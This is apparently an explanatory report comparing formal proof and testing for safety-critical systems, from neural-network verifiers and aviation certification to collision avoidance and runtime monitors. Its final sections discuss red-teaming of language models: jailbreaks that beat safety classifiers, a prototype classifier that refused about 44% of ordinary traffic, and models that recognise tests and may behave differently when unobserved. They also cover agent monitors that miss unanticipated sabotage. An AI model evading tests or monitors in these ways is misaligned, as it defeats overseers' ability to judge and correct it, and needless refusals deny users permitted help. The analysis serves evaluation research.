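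For 17 requirements, the model checker could rule out violations only up to a certain number of time steps. The search then found violations of 12 of them beyond that limit. In a model of two water tanks, the model checker had ruled out violations of eight requirements for fewer than 270 steps, and they failed at around 500 to 1,000 steps. Reports of a bounded proof therefore need to state its time limit.

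This comparison tested only one simple search method against one model checker, and both kinds of tool have since improved. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than real ones. But the competition results fit the same pattern, in which proofs are quick and decisive on small components and testing still works on systems too complex for proof.

### Proofs that turned out to be wrong

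Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. They may also analyse a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after each operation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly larger result than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs.

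Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to break the claims of a verifier called MIPVerify. They worked with image classifiers, where the claim is that no small change to a picture alters its classification. Their attack had three steps:

1. They adjusted a picture's brightness until the verifier could only just prove the claim.
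2. They found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors altered the classification.

The resulting pictures contradicted the proof. They are extreme cases that somebody has to construct, so they matter most where an attacker chooses the inputs. A verifier can avoid the problem by including rounding errors in its bounds, but they must be the errors of the system that will run the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

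Other wrong verdicts come from ordinary bugs. In VNN-COMP 2023, a competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, one team's tool reported proofs for every case in a benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (2024) recounts that the organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem with an external program the tool relied on. No other participant had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so no result contradicted the proofs.

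Competition organisers usually don't know the right answer either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof can earn full points.

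SoundnessBench addresses this with networks trained to fail on chosen inputs that ordinary attacks would be unlikely to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition included a benchmark of this kind, in which every case has a counterexample.

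We can allow for such bugs with Bayes' rule. Suppose a verifier proves 60% of safe systems but also wrongly "proves" 1% of unsafe ones. Starting from even odds, its proof raises the probability of safety to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.01), or about 98%. The proof is still very strong evidence. A clean campaign would need a detection power of about 0.98 to raise the probability as much, and we can rarely show that a campaign has that much power to detect small failures.

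Verified software outside machine learning has failed too, mostly in parts the proof did not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers and had machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
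| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols the proofs covered, so the proofs seem to have worked. The connecting code relied on false assumptions, for example about how the operating system behaves.

### Choosing between them, and combining them

Proof has a clear advantage when failures may be tiny or rare, like the one that 250,000 random runs missed on the F-16 model, because only a proof can rule out every such failure in a model. A failed proof attempt can also show engineers where the margin is smallest.

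Testing can exercise the real system, including parts that nobody thought to model. A run on a test track includes real glare on the camera and the actual rounding in the car's computer. Even in simulation, testers can run the actual control software instead of an idealised version. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show why this matters, because they were in code and assumptions that the proofs relied on but did not verify.

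The two methods cover different gaps, so it makes sense to use both where possible. Nejati and colleagues recommend starting with the model checker, because it is fast when it works, and testing whatever it cannot settle. CORA's developers simulate random runs first. If a run violates the requirement, they confirm the violation with a reachable set, because simulations contain numerical errors. If no run does, they attempt a proof.

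Engineers can also divide the scenario space. Suppose they prove the simulated braking controller safe for crossings in good light, which make up 90% of crossings in use. They then draw 3,000 random tests from the other 10%, and all pass. At 95% confidence, the overall failure probability is at most

0.1 × 3 / 3000 = 1 in 10,000

compared with 1 in 1,000 if they had spread the same tests over all crossings. The gain depends on the 90% figure, which has to come from real traffic.

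Tests can also check the proof itself. If a simulated run leaves the reachable set that a verifier computed for it, either the verifier or the simulator is wrong. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition for isolated networks, similarly compares sampled runs with its own bounds to detect bugs in verifiers.

Finally, engineers can prove what follows from an assumption, then test the assumption itself. The barrier certificate shows that one braking scene is safe if recognition takes less than 0.83 seconds. Developers can test whether it does on recordings of real crossings, with real glare and pedestrians, without simulating the rest of the drive. They can also measure recognition times in cars on the road and revisit the proof if any exceed the limit.

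## How aviation certification weighs tests and proof

Aviation authorities have long had to decide which claims need tests and which they can accept from analysis. For conventional airborne software, they rely on DO-178C, a standard from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Under the standard, developers have to show that they tested every requirement and can account for every piece of code, but not how many random simulations the software passed.

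### Tests traced to requirements

Engineers first assess the safety of the whole aircraft, working out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how much evidence the developers need.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition within a decision |
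| B | Hazardous | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

Developers write requirements, and at the higher levels they trace each piece of code to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and include abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* mentions equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

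They then measure structural coverage, the aviation term for code coverage. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no reason to be there. Writing a test just to run those lines would raise the coverage figure without showing why they had not run before.

The rule for Level A, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the panels that slow an airliner after landing must rise if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. If a programmer types "and" instead of "or", the panels rise only when all three conditions hold.

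| Armed | Wheels carry weight | Wheels spin | Requirement | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rise | Rise |
| No | No | No | Stay down | Stay down |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rise | Stay down |

The first two tests make the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for Level B, and both pass. Level A also requires a test like the third, which exposes the mistake. With three conditions, four tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take eight.

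DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level. Engineers can use a pump's failure rate to calculate the risk to the aircraft, but according to the standard, a software level should not be treated as a failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low, and the standard relies on disciplined development instead. Developers who ran 3,000 random tests without a failure could calculate a 3/n upper bound on the failure probability, but none of DO-178C's objectives requires one.

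This approach depends heavily on the requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so tests traced to those requirements could all pass. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter such a fault, and had based its severity rating on that assumption.

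### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. If a routine has to keep a command to a control surface within 20 degrees either way, tests can try values around the limits, while a proof can cover all 2^64 bit patterns of a 64-bit input.

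A proof does not run the code, so it produces no structural coverage. Developers who replace tests with proofs must therefore meet the purpose of coverage by showing that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or parts without a purpose.

Some tests must still run on the aircraft's own type of computer. A proof about source code does not cover errors introduced by the compiler, and a proof about the compiled program may still leave out timing, memory limits and hardware faults. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in similar places, where the proved code met the rest of the machine. A second supplement, DO-331, lets developers check a design model by simulation, but they still need to run tests on the aircraft's type of computer.

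Developers who rely on a verifier's output instead of checking it may also have to qualify the verifier under the DO-330 standard. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, from a NASA project, examined soundness problems in three categories of tools and rehearsed the qualification of two real tool sets. It also looked at chains of tools, in which an error in one tool can undermine the next.

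These questions predate the current interest in machine learning. *Formal methods and digital systems validation for airborne systems*, written to accompany an FAA handbook, suggested what to consider when developers offer formal methods in support of certification. The FAA's technical centre published *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (2016) when the main subject was still hand-written software.

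### Why structural coverage fails for a neural network

A single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of a neural network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

Suppose a network has 300 neurons, each of which passes on its value if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The code consists of loops that multiply and add, plus one comparison with zero. Any input that leaves some neurons positive and others negative takes this comparison both ways. But the 300 neurons have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and the network may apply a different formula in each. Many of these patterns can never occur, and the coverage figure doesn't show how many of the others the tests reached.

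Structural coverage also loses its purpose for neural networks. In ordinary software it can reveal code that no requirement called for, but a network's unwanted behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* points out that the standard's requirements-based testing also assumes software that does not adapt, which is a problem for networks that keep learning in service.

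### Where the authorities stand

Neither authority has finished its rules for learned components. EASA (2026) gave the dates of its main documents in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports on the agency's rulemaking. EUROCAE, a European standards group, and the engineering society SAE International are jointly drafting a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

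| Document | State in autumn 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending | General specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics |
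| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in July 2024 | Principles and plans, without detailed rules |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Networks trained before use on labelled examples, up to Level C |

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends the scrutiny of development to data and training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data". Applicants must test the network on data kept separate from training, check its response to small disturbances, and show that it behaves the same after transfer to the aircraft's computer. EASA will not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B.

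One EASA objective calls for quantifiable limits on generalization, meaning how much worse the network might do in service than on its data. A textbook result shows why this is hard. If training could have produced any of H different networks, then with 95% confidence the true error rate exceeds the rate on n training examples by at most

√((ln H + ln 20) / 2n)

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each could take 2^32,000,000 forms. If H is the number of possible forms, ln H is about 22 million. With a million training images, the limit is 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 111 billion images. If the developers instead test the finished network on images it was not trained on, H is 1 because they are considering only one network. Ten thousand such images then give a limit of 0.012.

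Sharper formulas exist for the first case, but fresh test data usually give a much tighter limit. Both calculations need independent draws from the operational profile. They limit only the average error rate, so a network could meet the limit and still fail every time in one rare kind of weather.

EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for this and for two related problems, assessing robustness and checking whether data are complete and representative. The consortium tried promising methods on toy problems and then on complex aviation uses, and published its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, in May 2024. The project's slides report "a notable lack of tools" for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. This affects the generalization limit too, because one cannot tell from the formula that the data came from the wrong conditions.

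Formal methods have a limited place in EASA's plans so far. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied them to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in ground maintenance. It found that formal methods could assess the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's objectives. The agency's conference paper lists verification, robustness testing and monitoring in service among the evidence the agency expects, but does not specify how much should come from simulation or proof. Developers also lack official guidance on methods and tools, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

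The FAA started from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The FAA plans to use existing requirements wherever they are adequate, begin with low-risk uses, and treat systems that are fixed after training separately from those that keep learning.

An early case is a Collins Aerospace program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed on a way for the program to comply. The program is at Level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the agreement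 is not a precedent for a network that flies the aircraft. The older algorithm should also make testing easier because the network's output can be compared with it, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such reference.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named the properties it expects applicants to demonstrate in a trained model. They include the expected error and the confidence in it, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Random tests can support a claim about expected error. A falsification campaign is better suited to looking for excessive sensitivity, and for a small network a proof may show whether there is any.

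The FAA objects that ARP6983 / ED-324 puts more emphasis on the development process than on evaluating the finished model. The objection is reasonable, because good records of how a network was trained are only indirect evidence of how it will behave. In ordinary software, development records are more direct evidence, since reviewers can trace a requirement to the code. But evaluating the finished model cannot replace control over data and training, because it relies on tests, and a model that passes them all may still fail in untested conditions.

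*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The committee's draft excludes networks that keep learning and anything above Level C. It also leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue, so developers could not use the draft for a braking controller that had learned by trial and error. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and was then aiming to publish in June 2026.

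### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers designed the rules of the established version, TCAS, around particular scenarios. According to the FAA's roadmap, the newer ACAS X replaces those rules with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. An optimization program then calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table, which does not change in flight.

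To measure the benefit, developers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet in US airspace. They simulated large numbers of encounters drawn from it and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

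If 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 100 with it, the ratio is 0.1. Because the encounters follow an estimated operational profile, the ratio indicates how much risk the system removes in real traffic, though it depends on the models of traffic and of how quickly pilots respond.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for individual failures in a prototype collision avoidance system. The search program controlled the random events in a simulated encounter, such as how the aircraft manoeuvred. It earned a higher score for bringing the aircraft closer together and for using likely events. The search found near mid-air collisions, which gave the designers plausible failures to study. It was not designed to estimate how often these failures would happen.

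A third group, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), used proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they proved the conditions under which a piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how the aircraft move and how the pilot responds. They then compared the theorem with a version of the real ACAS X table and found situations in which the two disagreed. A disagreement is not necessarily a defect, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later, but engineers can use it to decide where to look without relying on random encounters to produce the situation.

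The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which can also advise turns. The table in an early prototype took more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks of 300 neurons each to approximate it in about 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new verifier to check requirements such as how a network should respond to a distant, slower aircraft. They proved some of the requirements for many of the networks and found counterexamples to others.

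These requirements concerned the networks' output at a single moment, not whether the aircraft stayed apart as the encounter went on. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant responses to the advice, and another aircraft that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs remained correct, but the properties they established were too weak to guarantee collision avoidance.

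Large-scale encounter simulations and flight tests supported the performance standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. RTCA, the US body that also publishes DO-178C, released the standard in 2018. To get approval for its own unit, a manufacturer must show that the unit reproduces the published logic and that its software meets DO-178C. Stress testing and the proofs about the table helped engineers examine the design, but approval did not rest on them. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks did not support any approval, because the published standard for that version uses tables.

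### Runtime monitors

Developers can reduce the evidence they need about a learned component by adding a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks each command while the system is operating. If a command would lead to danger, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

For the braking controller, the monitor could use the barrier certificate, with radar measuring the gap. At 40 km/h on a road with a friction of 0.4, the car needs 15.7 m to stop. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to act, the car covers another 3.3 m, so the backup must start braking while the gap is still at least 19.1 m. A proof of this rule covers any command the neural network might give, including after retraining, but it still requires the radar to detect the pedestrian and the brakes to work as assumed.

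Testers can use the same idea in a falsification campaign by replacing the network with the search program, which can then choose any command. If the search finds no failure, that result is evidence about the monitor and the backup, and it stays relevant when the developers update the network. However, the search is harder because the space now includes every possible sequence of commands.

A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. If dangerous failures must occur less than once in 10 million hours, developers without a monitor need about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years, to show this at 95% confidence. If a monitor misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000, the network can be allowed one such command in 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous command to show at the same confidence.

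| | Network alone | Network with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free hours for the network | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Dangerous commands the monitor must catch without a miss | None | 3,000 |

With 100 copies running in parallel, the 30,000 hours take less than two weeks. (Since each of the two results has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%.)

The calculation holds only if the 3,000 commands resemble those the network would really give, in the conditions in which it would give them. If the monitor used the same camera as the network, headlight glare could blind both. The monitor might then catch 999 in 1,000 artificial errors but miss one in ten real ones. Dangerous failures would then occur once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times too often.

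A cautious monitor also intervenes unnecessarily. If it cannot measure the road's friction, it has to use the lowest friction the road might have. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car could safely start braking at a gap of 11.2 m, but the monitor would still brake at 19.1 m. In an aircraft, an unnecessary recovery manoeuvre may itself be dangerous.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, assessed runtime assurance and other ways to reduce risk. It concluded that aviation still needs significant advances in assurance and certification before learned components can safely perform critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA does not lower the level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Developers who want credit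 for a monitor therefore have to show that it can prevent the hazard and that it doesn't share the network's failures. If the monitor is conventional software, they can apply DO-178C and DO-333 to its code, but they still need evidence that its sensors work in the conditions that cause the network to make errors.

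## Clean red-teaming results on AI models

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude accepts any text, whereas a collision-avoidance network has one task and a fixed set of inputs. With the right tools, the language model can also run programs, browse the web and work for hours without supervision. Developers test these models by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model behave harmfully. Many of these searches are for jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Anyone who concludes that a model is safe because the testers found no such inputs relies on the same four premises as the braking engineers.

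| Premise | Braking campaign | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| The search would have found a violation | Search method and number of runs | Testers' hours, skill, access and incentives |
| The space contains everything that matters | Five parameters | Prompts, languages, tools and long tasks |
| The test gives the same verdict as reality | Simulator compared with road | Test conditions compared with ordinary use |
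| A run that passes is safe | STL formula | Harm policy, and the grader that applies it |

A clean red-teaming result depends heavily on the red team's effort and skill. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the team had stopped after five hours, its result would have been clean.

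The space of inputs is too large to cover evenly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. It sampled requests broadly but attacks much more narrowly.

The grader, often another language model, can also be wrong. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had penalised the model for translating hateful text, which its policy allows. A harmful answer that the grader wrongly passes doesn't lower the score, so it gives nobody a similar reason to investigate.

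### Where the comparison breaks down

A refusal gives little indication of how close the model came to answering, whereas a braking test shows how many metres the vehicle had to spare. Testers can score partial answers, but the scores may not change smoothly as a search approaches a jailbreak. A model's output is also partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the hundredth try.

Unlike pedestrians in the braking controller example, attackers study AI models for weaknesses and share what they find. A prompt that almost nobody would write by chance can become common the day after someone posts it online. An operational profile estimated before release is therefore a poor guide to attacks after release. Attack methods also improve. In February 2026 the UK AISI announced an automated method that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so clean results from testers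 without such a method are now weaker evidence.

The models also change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier test periods on the new model. Rerunning them shows whether old weaknesses remain, but not whether training has introduced new ones. New tools can matter even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with an appendix about always-on agents that run on Astra. A clean result for short conversations does not cover an agent that works continuously.

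### Anthropic's classifier bounty

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers as a safeguard for Claude. These separate programs check the model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Testers had ten questions, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

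Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and surveys to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues gave as their headline result that over 3,000 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak.

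The detailed results show how close the testers came. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions when the standard was half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but none had answers to more than five when the standard was full detail. In many of the best reports, the testers exploited the grading, and their answers were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

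One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had succeeded because a software error let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers, but it should count against a claim about the whole system because an attacker benefits whichever part fails.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refused everything would have passed the bounty too.

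In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public demo for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results.

| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Testers who passed every question | 0 of 183 | 4 of 339 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

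Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the demo. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The demo covered a narrower subject than the bounty, and its automatic grader gave testers quicker feedback than a real attacker would get.

We can still use the demo to judge how surprising the bounty's clean result was. If testers find a universal jailbreak once per 3,700 hours on average, the chance that 4,720 hours produce none is

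e^(−4720/3700) = 28%

So the bounty could easily have ended clean even if its system was no stronger than the one in the demo. Similarly, by the 3/t bound, 4,720 clean hours exclude only rates above one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, at 95% confidence. Both calculations assume a constant rate, but testers learn as they go (the problem of adaptive bias). The demo would also have been clean if it had ended after five days.

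Anthropic has since replaced the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank testers from the bounty platform HackerOne, two government institutes and the research group FAR.AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026), Anthropic announced that 1,700 hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak in the new system. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the demo, 1,700 hours would still turn up none 63% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the new system is stronger.

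### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test may use 1,000 prompts, while a popular model receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how a model would behave over many more prompts, even if no failures occurred in that test.

One approach starts from the elicitation probability p of each prompt, the probability that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This gives something like a margin, a measure of how close a failed prompt is to working. A prompt that works once in 10,000 tries is much closer to being a useful attack than one that works once in a million, though both will probably fail on the first try.

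The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a line like this for many distributions when the scores are high enough. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the researchers set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

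Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the best prompt reaches one in 10,000. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
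| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly give a clean result. But among 100,000 prompts of the same kind, one is forecast to work about once in 60 tries.

A model can also be likely to produce a harmful answer across many prompts even when no single prompt is a reliable attack. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

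Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts with automatically generated prompts about 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000, and in other experiments extrapolated by up to a factor of 1,000. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the worst-prompt settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

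Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries 75% of the time.

The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so chance in the test set can affect them considerably. Because the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, the method predicts what happens when the number of prompts grows, but not when attackers change their approach.

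Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for the worst prompt has different weaknesses from forecasting. The search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in use, or miss one because it covers the wrong kind of input. Developers can use both methods, forecasting for ordinary growth in use and searching for deliberate attacks.

### Models that recognise tests

A driving simulator that leaves out glare causes errors whether or not the controller can detect the simulation. But a language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, so the third premise can fail in exactly the cases where the model would otherwise misbehave.

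*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use and also collected earlier findings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collected more recent findings. In the table, "stated" means that the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test.

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Stated recognition in tests for covert misbehaviour | Up to a third of runs |
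| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Stated recognition as training progressed | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | Stated recognition in one alignment test | About 9% of transcripts |
| 12 models (2026) | Ability to tell tests from real use when asked | 0.76 to 0.89 |

The last row gives the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Within each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest. The rows measure different things in different tests, so they do not show that recognition of tests fell between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

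A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate of stated recognition is only a lower limit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests and gave this warning. Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition inside the network. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations.

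Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks it takes to be real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, the chance of a clean result is about 0.004%. If it recognises 80% of them, only 200 tests can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of a clean result is 13%. If it recognises them all, the result is always clean, however many tests are run.

It is less clear whether real models behave this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a model's saying that it recognised the test had little effect on its behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment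 because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues note that recognition can also cause false alarms, since a model may behave badly because it believes its actions have no consequences.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent coding tasks from its own staff's agents and had the model continue them from partway through, while a simulator imitated the responses of outside tools. Another model, acting as judge, had to pick the original run from a pair and chose correctly 52.5% of the time, close to guessing. This directly measures how closely the simulated runs resemble real ones, although a model that is better at recognising tests might notice differences that the judge missed.

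### What a clean report should contain

A clean result is much more useful if readers can tell how hard the testers looked and what they looked for. For the bounty, the main items would be:

- **Effort:** an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours by about 183 active testers
- **Skill:** a mixture of academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers
- **Access:** a description of the system's design, and usually one retry after feedback
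- **Claim:** no single report answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model

Readers also need the detection power. To estimate it, developers could train copies of a model that each have a known weakness, mix them with ordinary copies, and give them to testers who do not know which is which. If the testers find the weakness in 12 of 20 weakened copies within 100 hours each, the detection power for weaknesses of that kind is about 0.60. By Bayes' rule, a clean result from a similar 100-hour test would then raise the probability that a model has no such weakness from 50% to 71%. The estimated detection power is probably too high, as it is with planted faults in a braking controller.

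Testers must provoke a behaviour and the grader or monitor must then flag it, so detection power is the product of two probabilities. OpenAI measured the second probability for the program that monitors its coding agents. On two sets of known sabotage, the monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of cases. To simulate unanticipated misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least the second-lowest of its four warning levels, but it gave fewer than half the higher level they warranted. Human reviewers mainly read cases at that higher level or above, so they would probably not see most of the unanticipated ones. If testers provoked 80% of such behaviours and the monitor sent half of those to a reviewer, the overall detection power would be 0.40.

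### How developers and the UK institute word their results

System cards from 2026 contain several kinds of claim, and some are much easier to check than others.

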